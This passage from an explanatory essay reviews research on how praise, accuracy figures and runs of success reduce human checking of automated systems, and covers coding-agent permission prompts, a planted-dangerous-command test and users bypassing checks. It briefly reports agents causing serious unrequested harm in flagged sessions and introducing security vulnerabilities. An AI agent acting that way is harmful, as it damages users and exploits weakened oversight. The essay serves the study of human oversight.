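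A label can also fail to influence people who already trust the system. In *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids* (Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues, 2022), 494 Americans without medical training read about a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes and decided whether he needed to see a health professional. A mock symptom-checking app then advised the opposite of whatever they had chosen, and they decided again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see an icon representing AI, a photograph of a doctor or an ordinary company logo on the app's screen.

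Neither the icon nor the photograph reliably changed people's trust or their decisions. The odds of following the advice were 0.94 times as high with the AI icon as with the plain logo (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.57). This interval is wide enough that if 78% of people would follow the advice on the plain screen, anywhere from about 66% to 85% might follow it with the AI icon. A small picture is also a much weaker message than a public award.

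Overall, 77.7% of participants changed their answer to match the app, including 19 of the 34 who had said they were completely certain. Because so many people already followed the app, an endorsement had limited room to increase reliance. Kloft and colleagues also found a high starting point, with participants expecting an AI to help even after reading that it had harmed earlier users.

### Telling people how accurate a system is

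Organisations often praise a system by quoting its accuracy, and the same figure can sound better or worse depending on the wording. Vicente and Matute (2026) compared two wordings in the first experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. They asked 175 university students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. The students first had to pass a practice test, so they knew how to do this without help.

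They then classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendation shown above each one, followed by 25 without recommendations. Before the participants began, the researchers told 64 of them that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and told 52 that 80% were correct. The other 59 received no figure. About 17% of the recommendations were actually wrong, all of them for samples in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light.

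While the AI was advising them, students who had read "20% wrong" misclassified 13% of those samples, compared with 20% for students who had read "80% correct" and 29% for those who had received no figure. The two wordings did not differ significantly, so comparing them does not support Vicente and Matute's conclusion that it is better to emphasise error than accuracy. The only significant difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no figure, and only in the second half of the assisted task. The overall difference between groups in that task was not significant (p = 0.068) when the researchers accounted for which cell colour indicated disease.

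Earlier findings on the wording are also mixed. Vicente and Matute report that the choice between "correct" and "incorrect" made a difference in a letter-detection task by Lacson and colleagues, but not in a survival exercise by Kim and Song. In Kim and Song's study, however, people trusted an AI less and accepted fewer of its recommendations when given a figure in either wording than when given none. This may be because people start by expecting an AI to be nearly always right, so even "80% correct" disappoints them.

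The students' own estimates complicate that explanation. At the end of the task, those who had received no figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the truth than the 27% estimated by the "20% wrong" group or the 35% estimated by the "80% correct" group. Yet the students given no figure made the most mistakes on the samples that the AI got wrong, following it in the one area where it was systematically unreliable.

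General background about a system may have the opposite effect from an accuracy figure. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan asked 40 students to look for knives in 400 X-ray images of luggage, with help from a system that was 70% reliable for half of the task and 90% reliable for the other half. The students completed a trust questionnaire halfway through and at the end. Some had received a description of how the system worked and was developed, with a warning that its credibility was not yet established. Their trust scores averaged 6.90, compared with 5.59 for those who knew only that they would have an automated aid.

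The description also made students more willing to accept the system's verdict that a bag contained no knife, but only when the system was 70% reliable. Students given the description agreed with 74% of those verdicts, compared with 63% for students without it. The study is small, but it suggests that comparing a praised system with an undescribed one may exaggerate the effect of praise, because some of the extra trust could come from knowing more about the system.

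### A model of why praise fades or lasts

A simple calculation can reconcile many of these results. It is a model of how a person might learn, not a finding about how people do. Suppose two new officers are trying to judge how often the fraud system is right. One has heard nothing about it, and the other has heard that it is excellent. In Bayesian statistics, a person's belief before seeing the evidence is called a prior, and a convenient prior for a success rate is the Beta distribution. Someone with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior updates their estimate as follows:

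estimated accuracy = (*a* + cases found correct) / (*a* + *b* + cases checked)

The officer who has heard nothing starts with Beta(1,1), which gives an estimate of 50%. The other starts with Beta(19,1), which gives 95%. If the system is really right 80% of the time, and both officers check the same cases, their estimates change like this:

| Cases checked | Found correct | Officer who has heard nothing | Officer who has heard praise | Gap |
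|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 95% | 45 points |
| 20 | 16 | 77% | 88% | 10 points |
| 200 | 160 | 80% | 81% | 2 points |

The praise makes a large difference at first and almost none after 200 checked cases. This fits the early advantage of expert labels and the way the difference disappeared in Mayer's experiment. It also fits the imaginary safari. If people learned the result each day, the same two priors would give estimates of 96% and 98% after 21 days with no failures, so good reports would have added little by then.

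However, the gap shrinks with the number of cases checked, not the number the system has processed. If both officers open only one file in ten, then after 200 cases they have checked 20 and are still about 10 points apart. The effect of praise therefore lasts longest when praise also reduces checking. If the officer who has heard praise opens one file in ten while the other opens them all, their estimates after 200 cases are 88% and 80%.

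In an extreme case, the effect of praise never wears off. Suppose one score in five is wrong, and each officer opens a file only when she thinks the chance of a wrong score is above 10%. The officer who has heard nothing about the system starts with an estimate of 50%, so she opens the files. After 20 cases her estimate is still 23%, so she keeps checking. The officer who has heard praise starts at 5% and opens no files. Unless a complaint or an audit reaches her, she will still believe after 2,000 cases that the system is 95% accurate.

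The praise gives a new officer a Beta(19,1) prior, the same one the first officer would have after checking 18 cases and finding every one correct. That much confidence, or more, might be reasonable if the award's judges had independently re-examined a representative sample of decisions, but they looked only at speed and savings.

Real people differ from the model in several ways. With these two priors, if both officers see the same results, the one who has heard praise always has the higher estimate of the system's accuracy, however badly it performs. The model therefore cannot explain why people in the luggage experiment ended up following the "expert" less than the "novice". It also does not easily explain the result in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, where a description still affected trust after students had seen the right answer for 200 images. A trust score may reflect more than an estimate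 of accuracy.

Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found that a failure by an automated system changes people's trust more than a success does. This is consistent with the model. Someone with a Beta(19,1) prior raises her estimate by only about 0.2 points after one correct case but lowers it by 4.5 points after one error, because the error is much more surprising. But the study also found a contrast effect, in which people judge an event by comparison with what came before it, whereas the order of results makes no difference to the Beta calculation.

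The model also assumes, without proof, that praise can reduce checking. *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994) offers some indirect support. In that experiment, people examined less information and were more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when an automated decision-maker displayed high confidence in it. But confidence in a particular diagnosis differs from a general reputation, and it may be useful evidence if the system's confidence is usually well founded. In the safari experiment, which tested reputation directly, other people's reports had at most a temporary effect.

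## How a run of success reduces checking

In the imaginary safari experiment, people checked less as the robot kept succeeding. Human factors researchers found a similar pattern in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. More recent studies have looked at programmers who supervise AI agents and doctors who use AI for diagnosis. A good record often reduces checking, but it is harder to establish when checking less is a mistake.

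### Constant and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. For some participants the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

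After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability noticed substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or varied.

Success can't be the whole explanation, because for some of the people with constant reliability, the routine performed poorly throughout. They may have checked less because the system had become predictable. Other studies that Merritt and colleagues review do find that the level of reliability matters. In one, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who monitored without automation.

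Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributes complacency to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks tends to favour those that only they can do over the one a machine is already doing. As long as the machine is right, this does no harm and leaves more time for other tasks. Eye-tracking studies support this explanation, since operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. However, two research teams put the monitoring task in the middle of the screen and still could not eliminate complacency. Merritt and colleagues conclude that complacency depends on attention as well as on where people look.

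Their own survey of 475 people also fits this explanation. They asked about attitudes to monitoring automation under a heavy workload, then how often respondents would check various systems in hypothetical situations. People with more favourable attitudes to monitoring said they would check more often (the correlation with complacency was -0.42), and these attitudes predicted the answers better than a general tendency to trust machines did. The evidence is limited because people may not check as often as they say they would.

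If the attention explanation is right, a benefits officer who only reviews scores should keep noticing errors for longer than one who also answers the phone and handles new claims, even if the system has the same good record in both offices.

### What an optimal monitor would do

In 2000, the human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how others used the word "complacency". In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal. They argued that people are complacent only if they check less than an optimal monitor would. Even an optimal monitor will miss some faults, because someone with several instruments to watch cannot look at all of them at once.

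Applying this standard requires a rule for when a check is worth making. Let *e* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the fault if there is one, *L* the loss that catching it averts, and *k* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *k*

Suppose a check costs 20 euros and catches 80% of faults, and each fault caught saves 1,000 euros. The threshold is then 20 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 2.5%. The agency should check every decision if more than 2.5% are wrong, because below that rate checking costs more than it saves.

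The rule works better on groups of similar cases than on an overall average. In the earlier example of a 99% accurate system, the error rate was 6% for self-employed claimants and about 0.4% for everyone else. The average of 1% is below the threshold, so an agency that looked only at the average would stop checking. But checking a self-employed claimant would cost 20 euros and prevent an average loss of 48 euros.

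The rule also leaves out what a check reveals about other cases. At a fault rate of 1%, checking 200 randomly chosen decisions would cost 4,000 euros and avert losses of only 1,600. But if the fault rate rose to 6%, those checks would find about ten faults a month instead of one or two, and the agency would have reason to investigate. If it checked nothing, it might not learn about the change. An optimal monitor who cannot be certain of the fault rate will therefore usually keep checking some decisions, even when the checks cost more than the losses they directly avert.

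The person who does the checking often doesn't bear the loss. An officer who opens a file spends her own time, while a wrongly stopped payment hurts the claimant. The rate of checking that is best for her may be too low for the agency. The agency's rate may also be too low for the public, because the agency counts only its own losses in *L*.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* defines the best way to divide attention during a simulated flight with one automated task. In this model, the best division was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than they could have. But these people became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that growing complacency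 explained their poor monitoring.

The model's result differs from the simple rule that a lower fault rate justifies fewer checks. Whether a researcher calls someone complacent can therefore depend on how the model treats the effort of checking and the consequences of missing a fault.

### How the record improves when people check less

The first agency's reversals could have fallen simply because its officers were checking less. A record that improves in this way can also persuade a manager to cut checking further. Suppose a second benefits agency also makes 10,000 decisions a month, of which 4% are wrong. With the same costs and catch rate, a check averts an average loss of 32 euros, so checking everything pays. After a good year, however, officers start checking only one decision in ten, chosen at random:

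| Each month | Checking every decision | Checking one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 400 | 400 |
| Faults recorded | 320 | 32 |
| Faults that get through | 80 | 368 |
| Cost of checking | €200,000 | €20,000 |
| Loss from faults that get through | €80,000 | €368,000 |

The manager's report lists the recorded faults and the cost of checking, both of which have fallen by 90%. The faults that got through aren't in the report because nobody found them. But the total cost has risen from 280,000 to 388,000 euros a month.

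If the manager divides recorded faults by all 10,000 decisions, the apparent fault rate falls from 3.2% to 0.32%. This is far below the 2.5% threshold, so a manager who applied the cost rule to it would stop the remaining checks too. The correct denominator is the 1,000 decisions that officers checked. They found 32 faults in those, which is still 3.2%, and dividing by the 80% catch rate gives the true rate of 4%. This correction works only because the officers chose the decisions at random. If they had opened only suspicious-looking files, the fault rate in those files would probably be higher than in the rest.

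An officer can make the same mistake from her own experience. If she checks all of her next 200 decisions, the chance that she finds no faults is about 0.2%. If she checks 20 of them and signs the other 180 on the score alone, the chance is about 52%. If she finds no faults in those 20, she could easily remember all 200 decisions as being without a problem.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents can produce long runs of harmless requests in a single afternoon. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that an automated classifier would take over most of these approvals by default. The announcement includes an experiment on how well people review such requests.

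A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. A classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers refused 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed.

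Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with a run of success reducing checking, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. People who approve everything without reading get through prompts faster, so they may have been more common among those who reached 50. Tiredness or boredom could also have lowered the catch rate without any change in how much testers trusted the agent.

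Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command than ordinary users would. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Even if ordinary users caught twice as many dangerous commands, they would still approve nearly three-quarters of them.

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts in normal use, and interprets this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. But a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of commands were harmless, so the planted commands are much better evidence of reflexive approval.

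Users behave differently when Claude Code presents plans for approval, rejecting 39% of them. They have not stopped using their judgement altogether, although a rejection may only mean that they prefer another approach. In separate economic research, Anthropic estimates that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in a session but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the work. Concentrating on plans could be sensible, since users are more likely to find something worth changing there.

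Skipping the prompts is harder to justify when a mistake could be very expensive. Suppose reading a prompt properly costs 20 cents of a programmer's time and catches 80% of dangerous commands, each of which would do 5,000 euros of damage. By the cost rule, reading saves money if more than one prompt in 20,000 is dangerous. A user could see no such command for months and still be wrong to stop reading.

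Many users have arranged to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions now start with permission checks bypassed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But people chose which mode to use and a model graded the harm, so the method of approval may not explain the whole difference.

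Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares usage data from new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent stops or the user interrupts it.

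Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That could be a better use of attention, although users can stop a destructive command only if they are quick enough. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

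Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of scrutiny. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. The comparison may also be between different kinds of people, since those who stay for 750 sessions are probably more satisfied with the product than those who leave after ten.

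Some of the reduction in checking may be justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have intervened less because there was less to correct. Without a separate count of missed faults, it is unclear whether they were also noticing less.

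*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of coding sessions, found that Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they divided the work with it. Even when they left all the code-writing to the agent, they objected to its response after about 46% of prompts, which suggests they were still paying attention. Yet changes written entirely by agents introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of those written entirely by people. Users can object often and still miss faults that have no visible effect when the program runs.

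### Why people keep approving

Approval logs do not record why someone approved a request. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about their reasons and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

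Other answers had little to do with trust. One interviewee said they stopped reviewing almost entirely when they had three hours to deliver the work, and another said there were too many requests to read them all. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

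People relaxed less about some requests than others. Among respondents, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This roughly matches the cost rule, but it depends on people recognising risky requests. Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do that, even though the planted commands were clearly dangerous.

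The survey relies on what people remember and are willing to admit, and the researchers think it probably underestimates the share who had become less careful. They recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not apply to programmers in general. The answers are more useful for showing that several causes exist than for measuring how common each one is.

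The reason users approve actions matters if a permission system learns from their approvals. A user may approve a hundred actions of one kind because they are tired, but software that treats those approvals as considered choices may stop asking. The user then has no chance to refuse later actions of that kind, and the record contains no sign that anything was wrong.

### When an AI's reliability falls

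A run of success is most dangerous when the system's accuracy then falls. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated this with 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its recommendations to be right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

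Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the sound themselves first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Making people decide first is a common proposal for reducing automation bias, because it gives them their own opinion to compare with the machine's.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The physicians still rejected some of the AI's recommendations in the last block, where following all of them would have meant a score of zero. But their answers were worse than they would have been without help. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, initial accuracy did not fall significantly across the four blocks, so the drop in their final accuracy came largely from changing correct answers to match the AI.

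Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance overall. In the last block, physicians who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The pattern across the blocks differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.037), but the reported averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly -2 to 27 points for the last-block difference. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that deciding first is a reliable safeguard, but only weak evidence that it worsens performance.

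Few people noticed that the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. When the researchers asked about the experiment afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. Even when asked directly about changes in the system, only 18 reported a decline. Average trust fell only slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

Divided attention does not easily explain these results. In the flight simulation, people noticed failures efficiently when monitoring was their only task, but the physicians had only one task and could replay each recording freely. Heart sounds can be ambiguous, and nobody told the physicians whether their answers were right. When they disagreed with the AI, they had to decide which was wrong. Schlicker and colleagues found that physicians who decided first lost confidence in their initial answers sooner than they lost trust in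 the AI, although those answers had not become less accurate. The researchers tentatively suggest that the 96% figure may have led physicians to doubt themselves.

The trial also has limits as a test of past success. The physicians saw only ten cases before the AI deteriorated, so much of what they knew about its good record came from a figure they had read. The blocks always came in the same order. In the last one, the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so nobody can tell how much of the final drop came from the AI's wrong answers and how much from the mismatch. A real system would probably fail more gradually or only on certain patients, which could be harder to notice.

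### After a visible failure

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2003 that people at first considered an automated decision aid trustworthy, but distrusted even a reliable one after seeing it make errors. Telling them why the aid might make mistakes increased their trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described a related pattern, which they called algorithm aversion. In their experiments, participants chose whether to stake their payment on forecasts from a statistical model or from a person. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

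Losing trust in a system does not necessarily lead to better scrutiny. An agency that abandons a fraud-detection system after a scandal may return to officers who make more errors than the system did, and it may check their decisions less because no computer is involved. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* reports that doctors and patients generally tolerate fewer errors from an AI than from a human physician.

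How sharply trust falls after an error depends partly on what people expected. Merritt and colleagues separated the perfect automation schema, mentioned earlier, into high expectations of automation and an all-or-none belief that a machine either works perfectly or is broken. The two were only weakly related, and only the all-or-none belief predicted a significant loss of trust after errors, so someone can expect a system to perform very well without abandoning it at the first mistake.

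*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of studies in medicine, also describes cases in which trust fell sharply after people saw errors, even though the AI was still performing within the expected range. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a month with a known error rate of 1% will get about 100 wrong, and a newspaper story about one of them is no evidence that the system has become worse. But if earlier checks could not have found that kind of error, it casts doubt on the system's good record, and the agency should recheck similar cases it had counted as successes.

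People also have to recognise a failure before it can change their trust. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as either highly or only slightly sensitive to a medicine. The physicians could have learned from feedback after treatment that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they struggled to do so. In one experiment the medicine was moderately effective for everyone, so a single patient's outcome would have revealed little, and the physicians could detect the error only by comparing results across many patients.

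Trust usually recovers more slowly than it falls. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* summarises earlier research as finding that trust drops quickly after errors and is often hard to restore fully, even once performance has stabilised. Slow recovery can be reasonable if overseers do not know whether anyone has fixed the fault. A few weeks without a visible error are poor evidence of a repair if the original fault went a year without producing one.

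An agency can calculate how long to keep checking more closely instead of waiting for people to feel confident again. If checks catch 80% of faults, finding none in about 150 randomly chosen decisions would put the 95% upper limit on the true fault rate at about the 2.5% threshold, since 3 / (150 × 0.8) = 0.025. These checks would cost 3,000 euros. The calculation would not apply if officers started counting before the repair or chose only easy cases. It also would not cover faults that the checks cannot detect, such as a forged document that both the officer and the system accept as genuine.

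## How expectations decide what monitors look for

An officer who expects the fraud system to be right can miss a fault even in a file she has opened. She may notice an odd bank statement and decide it is probably nothing, or she may stop reading before she reaches it. Psychologists have found that people who expect few faults demand stronger evidence before reporting one and search less of what is in front of them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that changed how common targets were or gave people something particular to look for. Few experiments changed what people believed about an automated system, so the connection to praise is partly an inference.

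### How much evidence is enough

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well someone can tell faulty cases from sound ones and how willing they are to call a case faulty. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with an automated aid that marked possible mines in sonar images of the seabed, half of which contained a mine. On one setting, the aid missed 11 of every 50 mines and raised false alarms on 6 of every 50 images without one. On the other, it missed 5 mines and raised 12 false alarms. It made 17 mistakes per 100 images on both settings and was about equally good at recognising mines, because the researchers had changed only how readily it raised an alarm.

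The theory represents how suspicious a case looks to the monitor as a number. For sound cases, this number varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For faulty cases, it varies by the same amount around a higher average, *d′*, which is the monitor's sensitivity. The larger *d′* is, the more easily the monitor can tell faulty cases from sound ones. The monitor reports a fault when the number exceeds a cut-off called the criterion.

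Researchers estimate both from the hit rate *H* (the share of faulty cases that the monitor reports) and the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of sound cases that the monitor reports). Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, give the standard formulas:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, and *c* is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive *c* means the monitor leans towards saying nothing is wrong.

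The best cut-off depends on how common faults are. If a share *p* of cases is faulty, and a missed fault is as bad as a false alarm, the monitor makes the fewest mistakes with this cut-off:

*d′*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d′*

The logarithm is zero when half the cases are faulty, and it grows as faults become rarer. With this cut-off, the monitor catches the following share of faults, where Φ gives the area under the normal curve to the left of a point:

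*H* = Φ(*d′*/2 − ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d′*)

For a monitor with a sensitivity of 2 who reviews 10,000 cases, the results are:

| Share of cases that are faulty | Best cut-off | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 793 of 5,000 | 793 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 539 of 1,000 | 161 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 90 of 100 | 5 |

The monitor is just as skilled and attentive when 1% of cases are faulty as when half are. It is rational for her to miss 90 of the 100 faults, because when faults are so rare, even a fairly suspicious case is probably sound. If she kept her cut-off at 1.0, she would catch 84 faults but raise about 1,570 false alarms. A low catch rate is therefore not enough to show that a reviewer is complacent. However, her 90 misses and 5 false alarms add up to 95 mistakes, hardly fewer than the 100 she would make by approving everything unread.

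An organisation that considers missed faults much worse than false alarms should want a lower cut-off. If 1% of cases are faulty and a missed fault is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off returns to 1.0. The organisation must then pay to handle the false alarms, or give its reviewers better evidence to raise their sensitivity.

Praise could affect this calculation because a monitor sets her cut-off by the fault rate she expects, which may differ from the true rate. Suppose 10% of cases are faulty, but an award has persuaded her that only 1% are. She therefore uses a cut-off of 3.3 and catches about 97 of the 1,000 faults. With accurate expectations she would have caught 461, so her mistaken belief accounts for about 364 of her 903 misses.

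### Missing rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, demonstrated the prevalence effect by asking people to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. The false alarm rate was only 0.03%, so it is hard to tell whether people had become more reluctant to report ambiguous objects or had not seen the tools.

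In a 2007 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues had people search for guns and knives in simulated airport X-rays. Misses rose considerably when the share of bags containing a weapon fell from 50% to 2%. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, report that this happened mainly because people needed stronger evidence before reporting a weapon. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that some misses are accidental key presses, because people who nearly always press the "absent" key start pressing it too quickly. Some later experiments therefore ask participants to confirm each answer. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect is hard to remove and also occurs in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

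The best evidence from ordinary work comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal caseload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases in the clinic had cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% in the laboratory. In the laboratory, at least one of the six found each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and seven of the 15 were found by all six.

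The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. By the formulas above, *d′* was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If the radiologists had only become stricter, the same fall in false alarms would have come with a rise in misses from 12% to about 17%, not 30%. This is a rough estimate from combined results, but it suggests that a stricter criterion was not the only cause of the additional misses. The radiologists may have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, or it may have been harder to concentrate there.

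The comparison could not separate the effect of rarity from the effect of the setting, because radiologists in a real screening clinic would have realised at once that something was wrong if half the mammograms had shown cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since people should try harder when they think the patients are real.

Whether reviewers ever learn the right answer also matters for silent faults. Lyu and colleagues asked people whether coloured dots were blue, and analysed the answers of 51 of them. At first, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the colour range, but partway through, the researchers cut this to 10%. When people were told after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer ambiguous dots blue, as the prevalence effect predicts. Without this feedback, the same people called more of them blue.

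Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback become more cautious because they notice that more of their mistakes are now false alarms, while people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and compensate. A benefits officer who never learns whether her decisions were right might therefore flag more borderline cases as real faults become rarer. But in a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had first worked with feedback did not loosen their standard once it stopped. An officer who learned the job with regular feedback might also keep a strict standard afterwards. The task also had people judge one object at a time, whereas an officer has to find a fault before she can judge it.

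### Searching less of the file

When targets are rare, people become stricter about what they report and also decide sooner that nothing is there, as Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*. The quitting threshold is the point at which someone gives up searching. Eye-tracking research summarised in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* indicates that in more than a third of missed cancers, the radiologist never looked directly at the area around the cancer.

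Suppose an officer reads three of the ten documents in a file and catches 84% of the faults in those three. If faults are equally likely in all ten, she catches about 25% of the faults in the file. Telling her to be more suspicious would produce more false alarms in the three documents she reads without revealing any faults in the other seven.

People may also search well for familiar faults while missing unfamiliar ones. In a laboratory experiment described in *How did I miss that?*, people looked for specific objects and for anything in certain broad categories. When only a fifth of the targets were category targets, people missed 37.5% of those and 5% of the specific objects. When both kinds were equally common, they missed 23% of the category targets and 9% of the specific objects. The difference disappeared when category targets were four times as common as specific ones. An officer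 with a list of known signs of forgery and a general instruction to watch for anything unfair may have a similar problem, especially if she rarely sees an unfair decision.

*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes results from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The items presumably also differed in how easy they were to see, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, an overseer who finds most faults can be very poor at finding a particular rare one.

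People can look directly at something and not notice it because they are concentrating on another task, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small rounded growths that can be cancerous. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing the gorilla, and eye-tracking showed that most of them had looked directly at its location.

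Radiologists have no professional reason to look for gorillas, so missing one is not a medical error. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a research review, also describes experiments that used findings a doctor would want to know about, such as a large breast mass. Everyone in the gorilla experiment had the same task, so the experiment cannot show how many would have noticed the gorilla with a different task. It does show that a log of opened files, or even of eye movements, can overstate how closely someone examined the material. An officer searching for forged payslips may read a letter explaining a claimant's irregular income without realising that the system has misjudged the case.

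### Testing where the system should succeed

People also have to decide which cases to examine. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987), the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha described a common approach called positive testing. Someone with a hypothesis examines cases where it predicts a particular result, to see whether that result occurs.

A puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason illustrates the risk. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers that increase by two" might try 8, 10, 12. The actual rule is that the numbers increase, so every such test succeeds. To discover the mistake, the person has to try something they expect to fail, such as 1, 2, 3.

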